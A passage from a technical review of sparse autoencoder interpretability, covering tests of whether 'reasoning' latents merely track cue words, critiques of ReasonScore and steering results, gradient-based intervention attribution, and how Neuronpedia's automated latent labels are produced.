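- False negatives are paraphrases that keep the reasoning but change the wording. One counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that highest value.

Gemini wrote five examples of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and the search stopped early once three of each were valid. Gemini then decided whether the latent was genuine.

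It accepted none of the 248 latents from the main configurations, a sample of the 364 context-dependent candidates, and was highly confident in 236 of those verdicts. It also rejected all 126 latents tested in the other configurations.

Some published cases are convincing evidence that a latent tracks a cue. Latent 4010 in Gemma 3 4B is as active on "First, I need to" in a passage about wiping crumbs off a table as it is when the phrase comes before a sum. It is inactive on a paraphrase that works out how many stamps a girl has left after losing one, so the phrase clearly explains the latent's activity better than reasoning does.

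Others depend on what counts as reasoning. In one text that Gemini gave as an example of non-reasoning, a speaker tries to determine whether car tyres need air by finding the recommended pressure and working out which tyre looks low. Most people would call that practical reasoning. Some paraphrases, conversely, leave out the reasoning in the original. One original plans an answer about the ethics of AI step by step, but its paraphrase simply states that the risks are greatest during data collection. If the latent responds to planning, it should be inactive on that paraphrase.

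The researchers measured the activations by running the texts through the model under study, so the measurements don't depend on Gemini's judgment. But Gemini wrote the texts, treated them as valid examples of reasoning or its absence, and gave the final verdict. Ma and colleagues describe no check by human raters or a second language model. They also don't run the procedure on a latent already known to track its concept, such as one for a language, so it is hard to say how closely a latent would have to track its concept to pass.

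A latent might have to be almost perfect to pass this test. If it responds wrongly to only 5% of the texts of each kind, the chance of at least three errors in 50 attempts is 46%, even with random texts. Gemini's texts were not random, because it used the results of earlier attempts to target the latent's weak points. A few counterexamples can refute the claim that a latent tracks only reasoning, but they don't measure how often the latent is wrong.

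Still, these counterexamples were easy to find. Across 153 latents, 75% of the searches ended within two rounds, which means that at least three attempts of each kind had succeeded out of ten or fewer. Only three searches used all ten rounds. The searches would have taken longer if the latents failed only in rare, obscure cases.

### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such latents. They write the activation on a reasoning text as

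$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that appears in every reasoning text, and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between texts, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. It is random, with a typical length of 1, and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The autoencoder has exactly one latent for each of the $k$ directions, all at right angles, and chooses the code $z$ that minimises

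$$\lVert h - Wz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

In the solution, each latent equals the value of $h$ along its direction, moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or zero if that value is smaller than $\lambda/2$ in magnitude.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, so that every value shrinks by 0.2. The cue lies along one direction, so it drops from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. If the varied content spreads over 100 directions, its typical value along each is 0.1, and most of these values shrink to zero. The code then preserves only about 1% of the content's squared length. If the content spread over four directions, the code would preserve about half.

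The theorem generalises this example. The expected squared length that survives from the varied content is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ and $b$, this falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. A second theorem covers TopK, where a fixed number of active latents can capture only a shrinking share of the content.

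The most important assumption is that the cue is the only thing reasoning texts have in common. If the model had a direction for "the last step was wrong", active whenever it backtracks, that direction would be as stable as the word "wait", and the same theorem would imply that the autoencoder keeps it. The theorem favours any stable and concentrated direction, so experiments are needed to determine whether that direction represents a word or an internal state.

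The theorem also takes the dictionary as given, whereas a real autoencoder learns far more latents than dimensions and can develop separate latents for many kinds of content. Most of the tested autoencoders use JumpReLU, which doesn't shrink the values it keeps. In the example with 100 directions, a JumpReLU-like cutoff of 0.2 that also let negative values through would preserve about 26% of the content instead of 1%. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for the experiments, not as a description of how autoencoders train.

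### ReasonScore

The work they question includes *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025), which starts from words such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". The idea is that these words mark when a model is reasoning, so latents active around them should take part in that reasoning.

Galichin and colleagues found the words by comparing DeepSeek-R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems, which is a better-matched contrast than web text. They listed the words with the largest increase in frequency, removed those that are very common in books, and chose ten by hand.

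They then scored the 65,536 latents of an autoencoder on layer 19 of the R1-trained Llama model. ReasonScore is a variant of Cywiński and Deja's score, which compares a latent's share of the total activation in two sets:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^R}{\sum_j \mu_j^R}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^N}{\sum_j \mu_j^N}$$

Here $\mu_i^R$ is the latent's mean activation in windows around the ten words, from two tokens before to three after, and $\mu_i^N$ is its mean activation everywhere else. $H_i$ is the entropy of the latent's activation over the ten words, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a latent is active around only one of the words, $H_i$ is 0 and the latent's score can't be positive. The factor $H_i^{0.7}$ is 0.43 if the activation is split equally between two words and 1 if it is split equally among all ten.

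The entropy factor removes latents that respond to a single word, but it favours latents that respond to the whole group. A latent for hesitant wording would score very high whether or not any reasoning was taking place. The score therefore can't rule out that a latent tracks vocabulary rather than reasoning, because its concept set is defined by vocabulary.

It is uncertain how closely reflective wording follows reasoning. *ReflCtrl* (2025) studied a direction associated with reflection, though not an autoencoder latent. The direction helped predict whether the model's answer was correct, and the steps just before a reflection had higher entropy (the model was less sure of the next token). This suggests that reflective wording can accompany a real internal state. However, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's base model already writes "Aha" and "wait" before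 any reinforcement learning, and that self-reflection in the trained model does not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

Galichin and colleagues picked 46 latents by hand from the 200 with the highest ReasonScore. They read the passages that activated each latent and the output tokens it affected, and kept the latents that seemed to match uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They did not look for texts that would prove these interpretations wrong.

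Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues' best argument against a pure word detector comes from a comparison with the base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained an autoencoder on the base model with ordinary text, then continued training after switching to reasoning texts, the reasoning model, or both. They counted a latent as present if the new autoencoder had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. In the fuller figures from the conference version (2026), none of the 46 latents were present at the start, 4% appeared after the switch to reasoning texts alone, and 51% or 60% appeared after both switches, depending on which was made first.

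The base model received the same words, so if the 46 latents only detected those words, more of them should have turned up at that stage. But the method misses many latents, failing to find at least 40% of them even under the final conditions. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that training may rotate a direction enough to hide it. The comparison also covers only decoder directions, so it could miss a detector for "wait" that persisted while its effect on the output changed.

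Ma and colleagues tested the same autoencoder, but they chose their own top 100 latents by Cohen's $d$ against the Pile and don't say how many of the 46 were among them. Injected tokens affected 77% of their candidates on the maths data and 59% on the general questions. Gemini then rejected all 40 of the context-dependent latents it examined. Ordinary contrastive selection therefore probably finds cue latents in that autoencoder, but the 46 remain untested. Running the counterexample search on those 46 would test them directly.

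Later work still relies on ReasonScore. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, cites it as "direct evidence" that sparse latents can expose internal reasoning mechanisms.

### Steering results on both sides

Galichin and colleagues also steered with their latents, adding the decoder direction at twice the latent's maximum activation. Steering with latent 61104, which they associate with uncertainty, raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 53.3% to 66.7%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise is from 16 correct answers to 20, and the standard error of the unsteered accuracy is about nine percentage points. Most of the other latents in their table also beat the unsteered model, but they all share one baseline, so an unlucky baseline run would make every latent look useful. The table has no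 random latents for comparison.

The paper describes the steered model as thinking for longer. This is true for several latents, but steering with latent 61104, which gave the largest gain on AIME, made the reasoning slightly shorter on all three benchmarks.

Ma and colleagues used the same steering formula and strength on Gemma 3 12B, with its three top-ranked candidates for the maths data. The results don't fit the abstract's claim that this "yields minimal changes".

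| Benchmark | No steering | Latent 1053 | Latent 0 | Latent 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

GPQA Diamond consists of hard science questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 13.6% suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. The steering strength was probably too high for this model, and without a comparison to random directions at the same strength, we can't tell whether the latent mattered. The drop is more than minimal, but it isn't evidence that the latent represents reasoning.

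Neither set of results can show what the latents respond to. A latent for the word "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, and that text might then lead the model to check its work. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), steering with vectors for confidence cut the number of reflection steps on AIME problems from 90.5 to 33.8. This large drop could occur whether the vectors track the concept or a cue.

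### Paraphrase, translation and matched controls

The paraphrase test is also useful for many concepts other than reasoning. Che and Li's pairs of common and rare names amount to such a test, and the known-entity latent only partly passed it. The test is fairest when the rewording clearly preserves the concept, as it does there because both names in a pair refer to the same thing.

Translation changes almost every word in a text, yet Karne's comparison of English and Russian sentences shows that many latents remain active after it. A single latent can be tested by translating the texts on which it is active and comparing its firing rate on the translations with its rate on unrelated texts in the same language. A higher rate on the translations rules out a particular English spelling as the explanation, but not a cue that can itself be translated, since a latent could respond to the word for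 "wait" in several languages.

The clearest passes come from physics. The "bright-clean" latent of Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues held up under matching and in most of the retrained autoencoders. The researchers could define its two classes by measurement, so nobody had to judge whether an example belonged to the concept. An event is "clean" if less than 5% of its light pulses and less than 5% of its total charge are flagged for incomplete readout, which often goes with noise.

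Their standard for a pass is also different. The latent's AUROC of 0.79 after matching means that in about one pair out of five, the noisy event has the higher activation. Anyone searching a large sample of events would find many exceptions, so a rule that rejects a latent after three false positives and three false negatives would probably reject this one too. Ma and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the claim that a single latent tracks reasoning alone. They leave open that some latents respond to both a cue and the reasoning, or that reasoning is spread over many latents.

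## Whether selected latents change the model's output

A latent can track a concept accurately and still have little effect on what the model writes about it. Later layers may not use the direction the latent adds, or may use it only at certain token positions. Other latents may carry the same information, so ablating this one changes little. The concept may also affect some outputs but not the one the researcher measures. Anyone who wants to steer with a latent or ablate it therefore needs evidence of its effect on the output, which a selectivity score doesn't provide.

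Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They selected 39 latents for such questions and ranked them by their importance measure. Ablating the top latent hardly changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though that ablation changed the activations only a quarter as much. They picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it only illustrates the problem.

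### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that mainly reflect the model's input from latents that mainly affect its output. It gives every latent two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction most promotes, a list much like the "positive logits" on a Neuronpedia page.

The input score uses 20 to 100 passages on which the latent is strongly active. It is the share of passages in which the token with the highest activation is on the list of tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes. A score of 0.8 means that the latent peaks on a listed token in 80% of the passages.

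The output score requires an intervention. They run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the latent's activation by ten times the highest activation of any latent on that prompt. Then they find the listed token that the model now ranks highest and compute

$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the intervention minus $P$ without it. The rank makes little difference. In a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6% of its probability, so the score is practically the increase in the probability of the best listed token.

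Two of their examples show how steering can differ. The model had to continue the words "She saw a".

| | Latent for "primary", layer 8 | Latent for "hair", layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Moderate steering | a sentence about a teacher, counted as no effect | a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair |
| Strong steering | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

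Under strong steering, the "primary" latent made the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent therefore affects the output by producing what usually follows its concept. The few latents that score high on both measures tend to behave similarly. For example, steering with one whose top listed token is "contact" produced repeated mentions of "lenses".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Latents rarely scored high on both.

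The scores work best for concepts that a few tokens can express. A latent for sarcasm might be active on all kinds of words and change the tone of the output without promoting any particular token, and it would then score low on both. A latent with a low input score may therefore still respond to a concept.

To test whether the output score can guide steering, the researchers generated 50 short continuations per latent and counted the listed tokens in them. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens per continuation across all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 across those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. Choosing only latents from later layers raised the average to about 0.8, so depth explains only part of the gain. The test is somewhat circular because the score and the count use the same 20 tokens.

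AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, avoids that problem by rating whether the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. In Arad and colleagues' own runs on Gemma 2 9B-IT, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, improvements by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the benchmark's published results. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the published results for other methods cover all concepts. Prompting alone scored about 1.07.

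### Intervention attribution

The output score tests one strong intervention on one prompt. Guo and colleagues instead estimate the effect of a specified intervention on the prompts of interest. They call this estimate the intervention attribution.

Let $x$ be the model's activations at one layer for a prompt, and $F(x)$ the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ gives the rate at which the output changes for a small change in each coordinate of $x$. If an intervention changes the activations by $\Delta(x)$, the attribution is

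$$A(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x)^\top\nabla F(x)\right]$$

averaged over prompts. For steering, $\Delta$ is a fixed multiple of the decoder direction. For ablation, it is $-f_i(x)\,d_i$ at every token where the latent is active. Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 at a single token, and the gradient there implies that one unit of its decoder direction raises the output by 0.02. The predicted effect of ablating the latent is then $-0.1$.

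Attribution is a first-order estimate because it assumes that the gradient stays constant throughout the intervention. One backward pass per prompt, the same type of computation used in training, provides the gradient. Multiplication then gives the attributions of all latents.

### Why observation is not enough

Guo and colleagues prove that activations and outputs on ordinary prompts generally can't determine the attribution. An example with two coordinates, adapted from theirs, shows why. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every available text, so that the activation is either $(0,0)$, with an output of 0, or $(2,2)$, with an output of 2. At least three rules fit these observations perfectly:

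| Rule for the output | Output at $(0,0)$ | Output at $(2,2)$ | Effect of adding 1 to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 2 | $+1$ |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $2x_2-x_1$ | 0 | 2 | $-1$ |

A latent that tracks $x_1$ would correlate perfectly with the output under all three rules. But if its decoder direction changes only $x_1$, steering could raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. More texts with equal coordinates or a better selectivity score wouldn't help predict which, because every score would be the same under all three rules.

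The general result applies when the average change made by the intervention lies at least partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary. Without further assumptions about the model, any effect is then compatible with the observations. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so its activations could vary along at most ten directions, and almost all of a typical steering vector lay outside them. Larger samples would cover more directions, so the theorem alone doesn't determine how misleading selectivity scores are in practice. Researchers with access to the model can also avoid the problem by computing the gradient, which would distinguish the three rules.

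### How well the gradient predicts interventions

The experiments used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a public autoencoder at one layer. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals and birthplaces, finding antonyms, continuing patterns, and simple arithmetic. Guo and colleagues selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated on 1,755 others.

They compared the gradient with a linear probe that predicts the output from the projection of the final token's activation onto the latent's decoder direction. Multiplying the probe's slope by the size of the intervention gives a predicted effect. This prediction can be wrong if coordinates are correlated, as in the example above, or if the output depends nonlinearly on the activation. For example, if an activation is always $-1$ or $1$ and the output is its cube, a line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the output's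 derivative at both points is 3.

The table compares the two methods. The sign columns cover ablations of single latents that had a nonzero effect.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's slope (median) | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

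The probe's slope was typically more than 20 times as large as the attribution. Its sign predictions look worse than guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe uses only the final token, so it predicts no effect for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a noticeable attribution, but the probe predicted practically no effect for them. When Guo and colleagues averaged over positions instead, most of these cases disappeared, but the probe still overestimated the effects overall.

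For very small steering steps, the attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly. This mainly confirms that the computation is correct, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. The attribution also had the right sign for nearly all latents when the step was as large as the latent's highest observed activation, which is more informative. At five times that size, the attribution was off by more than half of its own value in most cases.

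Attribution also led to different choices of latents. Guo and colleagues compared rankings in 28 combinations of model and task, steering each candidate at its highest observed activation. Attribution ranked the most effective latent first in 16 combinations, their importance measure in 3, and the probe's slope in 1. In another test, they chose up to ten latents per task and ablated them together on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in every combination. They also had larger average effects than the sets chosen by the importance measure in three models, but not in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers designed this comparison after seeing their main results.

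The method's main limitation is that it is local. Suppose an activation is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the others, and the output is $x^2/4$. Ablation changes the output by 0 or $-1$, an average of $-0.5$, but the attribution averages $-1$ because the slope at 2 is steeper than the slope between 2 and 0. The probe gives the correct answer in this case. The prompts are also mostly short and have one known answer, whose probability serves as the output. It is still unknown how well the method would predict changes in tone or reasoning over a long generated text.

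### Neighbouring latents

When a concept is split across latents, some of them may be useful for steering even though their selectivity scores are low. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whether the highest-scoring latents make the best group. They steered Gemma 2 2B with the top 100, then replaced the lower half with 50 latents drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. They did this 32 times, and some of the new groups steered better than the top 100. Noise alone might explain this, but the result suggests that small differences in rank don't reliably predict which latents are useful for steering.

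Liu and colleagues then grouped high-scoring latents with their nearest neighbours (latents with similar decoder directions). On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, this raised steering success by 0 to 4.5 percentage points across three tasks. The largest gain was in making Llama's output less toxic, where success rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. Many gains were small, and the significance threshold was a lenient 0.1. Neighbours worked better than random latents from the same pool, so the improvement doesn't come merely from adding latents.

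It is less clear that the neighbours represent parts of the same concept. A latent labelled frustration or anger had a neighbour labelled profanity, with a cosine similarity of only 0.20. But a latent labelled differing values in relationships had neighbours labelled women's health at work and programming errors, with similarities of 0.54 and 0.44. Either the labels don't describe what these latents have in common, or similar decoder directions don't imply similar concepts.

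Khan and colleagues used the same geometry to predict how much steering a latent needs. They measured the smallest steering coefficient that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Latents whose 50 nearest neighbours had more similar decoder directions tended to need less steering. The rank correlation was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at $-0.546$, and weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, at about $-0.2$. It nearly disappeared near the end of Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation was positive over all latents, and there was none among the latents that reached the threshold.

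A possible explanation is that steering with one latent also moves the activation along its neighbours' directions. If two decoder directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 10 units of one also adds 4 units along the other. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer latents. A strong effect on refusals may therefore come from a whole cluster of directions. The geometry predicts how the latents rank by ease of steering, but not the coefficient each one needs. Khan and colleagues didn't test for side effects, which may also be greater where decoder directions are crowded together.

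### Detecting a concept and removing it

In image models, latents that locate a concept well can work poorly for removing it. Cassano and colleagues compared two removal methods that use the same latents. The first steers against the latents with a negative multiplier. The second uses them only to mark the parts of the image that contain the concept, then replaces the activations there with those from unmarked parts of the same image. The table shows how often an image classifier no longer recognised the object and how often a vision-language model found visible artefacts.

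| Source of the latents | Removed by steering | Removed by replacement | Artefacts with steering | Artefacts with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.4% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.1% | 94.0% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| Autoencoder for SDXL Turbo | 13.9% | 14.4% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

Without any intervention, 1% to 2% of images had artefacts. Steering removed the object slightly more often than replacement did with two of the four sets of latents, so its main drawback is lower image quality. For SAEmnesia, human annotators found an even larger difference in artefact rates on a sample of images, at 90.7% with steering and 10% with replacement.

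The likely cause is that large negative multipliers produce activations the image model doesn't normally encounter. At typical strengths, between 19% and 84% of the values fell outside their original range. Detection is also imperfect. Using SAeUron's latents, Cassano and colleagues removed the object in only 49% of images when they replaced just the marked patches, and in 85% when they also replaced the surrounding patches.

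### What an output effect adds to a claim about meaning

A latent's effect on the model's output is evidence about its decoder direction, not about when the latent is active. The "hair" latent makes the model write about hair, but its strongest activations never fall on the tokens it promotes, so it may respond to words that often come before "hair". The "primary" latent doesn't steer the model towards its concept, but this doesn't weaken the evidence that it responds to the word.

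A latent's effect also depends on the strength of the intervention. The unknown-entity latent had almost no effect on refusals when its activation was kept within its normal range. Ablating a latent on texts where it is naturally active is a more informative test of whether the model normally uses it, because the change is no larger than the latent's own contribution. If the output doesn't change, the latent may still represent the concept, since other latents can compensate for its loss.

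If a latent seems to track anger, a researcher could ablate it on angry complaints and check whether the model's replies become less apologetic. The model should still identify the product the customer is complaining about. If it doesn't, the ablation has damaged more than the model's processing of anger. To test whether the effect is specific to this latent, the researcher could also ablate other latents that are active on the same complaints and whose ablation changes the activations by a similar amount.

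## How labels are written

On Neuronpedia, a latent's label appears before most of the other evidence about it. A language model has usually written that label from a small sample of the latent's activations, so the label depends on which activations the model received, what other information came with them, and what instructions it had for describing them.

### From activations to a phrase

The research group EleutherAI maintains a widely used version of the procedure as a software library called Delphi. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes its six steps.

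1. Run a corpus through the model and the autoencoder. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a dataset for training language models, in passages of 256 tokens.
2. Store every activation above zero, with its latent and its position. Fewer than 60 latents were active at each token, so one layer produced at most 600 million values.
3. Choose examples. Each latent got 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens anywhere in the excerpt.
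4. Mark the active tokens in the text and list their activations after each excerpt.
5. Give the excerpts to the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B, and ask what the marked tokens have in common.
6. Keep the phrase that the explainer gives as its answer.

For one latent, the excerpts included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer labelled the latent as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

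Even at the last step, an explainer can return its reasoning instead of a label. One example is among the recent labels by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite listed on Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, a page about one of the site's labelling methods. This label, for a latent in a Gemma 3 27B-IT transcoder, is hundreds of words long, goes through several interpretations and breaks off while reconsidering them. It also repeats some of the instructions, which set a length of 3 to 20 words and rule out lists of tokens and padding such as "words related to".

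### From neurons to millions of latents

The procedure was used on neurons before it was used on autoencoder latents. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 of these labels, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 on a test of how well they predicted the neuron's strongest activations. So few labels scored this high probably partly because no short phrase fits a polysemantic neuron.

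Sparse autoencoders were meant to produce units that are easier to describe, but they also produce far more units to label. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods, $8,500 with its own pipeline and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $1,300 with Llama 3.1. Most of the saving came from cheaper scoring. Writing a label took a prompt of about 960 tokens, while OpenAI's method of scoring it took about 24,000. Paulo and colleagues later put the cost of writing a million labels at $200. Because labels cost so little, whole autoencoders now come with labels that nobody has read.

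### Neuronpedia's method names

Neuronpedia gives a method code and the explainer's name next to a label, such as "oai_token-act-pair · gpt-4o-mini". The prefix indicates where the method came from (OpenAI, EleutherAI or Neuronpedia itself, "np"), not which explainer was used. For example, the labels listed under *oai_token-act-pair* include some by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models as well as by OpenAI's.

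The rest of the code indicates what the explainer receives. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) details the first two methods in the table below, which it uses as baselines. The details of the other three come from Neuronpedia's descriptions of its methods, including *np_max-act* and *np_max-act-logits*.

| Method | Text given to the explainer | Other information | Typical label |
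|---|---|---|---|
| oai_token-act-pair | top 5 examples, as a list of tokens with a rescaled activation beside each | none | a long phrase, which completes a sentence about what the neuron finds |
| eleuther_acts_top20 | top 20 examples, as normal text with the active tokens marked | none | one or more full sentences |
| np_max-act | 24 tokens around each peak | the token at each peak | one or a few words |
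| np_max-act-logits | 24 tokens around each peak | the token at each peak, the token after it, and the 10 most promoted output tokens | one or a few words, sometimes beginning with "say" |
| np_acts-logits-general | 24 tokens around each peak | the same lists, with fewer instructions and examples | a short phrase |

The second method follows the format of Paulo and colleagues but uses only the highest activations, while they recommend a broader sample.

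Neuronpedia developed np_max-act-logits because the OpenAI method often failed on latents that predict the next token (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). One latent in a Gemma 2 2B transcoder activates most strongly just before the number 8, but under the old method even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers". The new method lists the tokens that follow each activation peak. For this latent they were all "8", and the explainer wrote the label "say 8". The tokens the latent promotes didn't help, because they were unrelated to the number.

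For another latent, the old method had produced a mixture of locations, political words and code. Under the new method, the explainer recognised the ten promoted tokens as cities and based its whole label, "cities", on them. The evidence for this label came from the decoder direction, although a reader would naturally take it to mean that the latent is active on the names of cities. Only labels that begin with "say" make clear that they are about the next token.

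The opposite problem can arise when the explainer's input omits the promoted tokens. On Neuronpedia, a latent in another Gemma 2 2B dictionary has the np_max-act label "explains", but "explains" is also the output token it suppresses most. The label may well be correct about the text on which the latent is active, but someone who relied on the label to choose a latent for steering would probably get the reverse of what they wanted.

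Lin acknowledges that the new method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts because it tends toward short labels and lists of tokens, though he had not yet found an example.

### One latent, several labels

Two explainer models sometimes give the same latent completely different labels. Three OpenAI models labelled latent 3553 in an autoencoder for Gemma 2B, all using the oai_token-act-pair method. GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations" and GPT-4 Turbo wrote something similar, but GPT-4o mini described discussions of economic agreements or negotiations. The passage displayed with all three labels cites the journal *Science of the Total Environment*.

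On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo described a GPT-2 small latent as "phrases related to elaboration or explanation", while GPT-4o mini described the same latent as gerunds and present participles. A researcher searching for latents about explanation would find this one only through the first label.

Labels from different methods can agree more closely than they appear to. A latent for Gemma 2 9B-IT on Neuronpedia has a long label about phrases that describe examples, explanations and levels of understanding, and a short one, "explaining how or what". These could easily describe the same pattern. Neuronpedia's two labels for a latent in Gemma 2 27B are harder to reconcile. One is "method or example", and the other is a long sentence about verbs that state what something is or does.

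When two labels for a latent disagree, a user can sometimes settle the matter in a minute with Neuronpedia's live test. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled a latent in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B "con", while GPT-4.1 nano labelled it "science/tech". Both labels fit the displayed passage, which is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". If the latent is active on "the convict confessed" and inactive on an enzyme passage that doesn't contain the letters "con", then "con" is the better label.

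### Labels and lists from users

Neuronpedia began as a game that Lin planned as a "Wikipedia for neurons", in which players without technical knowledge would write the explanations. Lin later turned it into a research tool for sparse autoencoders. Users can still contribute, but many contributions are now requests for a language model to write a label, which then appears beside a note with the name of the user who triggered it. Other labels carry the note "Triggered by @bot".

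Neuronpedia's page for one neuron (not an autoencoder latent) in GPT-2 small has two different labels. The older one, by GPT-4 Turbo, is about the names of people and places. The newer one, which a user requested from GPT-5, is about mentions of a particular basketball player together with sequences of repeated numerals. Neither label has a score.

After the first large set of GPT-2 autoencoders came out, Lin wrote that anyone could submit an explanation and that GPT-4 would score it. Scores, votes and comments check a label only after it is published, and Neuronpedia doesn't mention an editor or a required test before then. The published page of raw reasoning suggests that neither exists, at least for labels written in bulk.

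Neuronpedia has 1.3 million "community explanations", according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. At that scale, contributors presumably generated most of them by running language models over whole sets of neurons or latents, so "community" doesn't necessarily mean that a person examined each one.

Users can also bookmark latents and share them in lists, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*. A list for "deception", for example, is a useful starting point for a search. But if its curator found the latents by searching their labels for that word, the list provides no evidence beyond the labels.

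### Which activations the explainer sees

EleutherAI uses the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the highest activations all happen to follow "don't", an explainer given only those will produce a label that is too narrow. If the explainer doesn't account for the preceding word, it will produce the label "the word 'stop'", which is too broad.

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples. Using only the highest activations often gave specific, concise labels that described those examples well but did not fit the rest. A random sample of all activations gave labels that covered more of the latent's range but sometimes described the strongest examples less well. Taking equal numbers from each tenth of the range could produce labels too broad to mean much. EleutherAI also tried combining 20 examples from the top 200 with 20 from the whole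 range.

The highest-activating examples are a tiny share of the tokens on which a latent is active. The Gemma 3 latent for "here" is active on roughly 52,000 tokens of its corpus, so 20 examples cover 0.04% of them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue that this matters for neurons because their influence on the output is spread fairly evenly across inputs rather than concentrated at the highest activations. They describe each neuron as a weighted combination of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet".

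A label need not give every activation equal weight. EleutherAI suggests that weak activations tend to be less related to what the latent represents, so a random sample may be largely noise. Which activations to sample depends on how the latent will be used. If a researcher counts it as active whenever it is above zero, the label needs to cover weak activations. A label for the peaks is enough if the researcher uses a high cutoff or the maximum over a long text.

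### The corpus and the length of the text

An explainer can only describe text that the corpus contains. The corpora behind Neuronpedia's dashboards differ greatly in size and type.

| Dictionary | Passages | Tokens in total | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B | 10,000 of 128 tokens | 1.3 million | conversations with chatbots |
| Layer 0 dictionary with the "explains" latent, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 of 128 tokens | 2.1 million | the Pile |
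| Residual stream, GPT-2 small | 24,576 of 128 tokens | 3.1 million | web pages |
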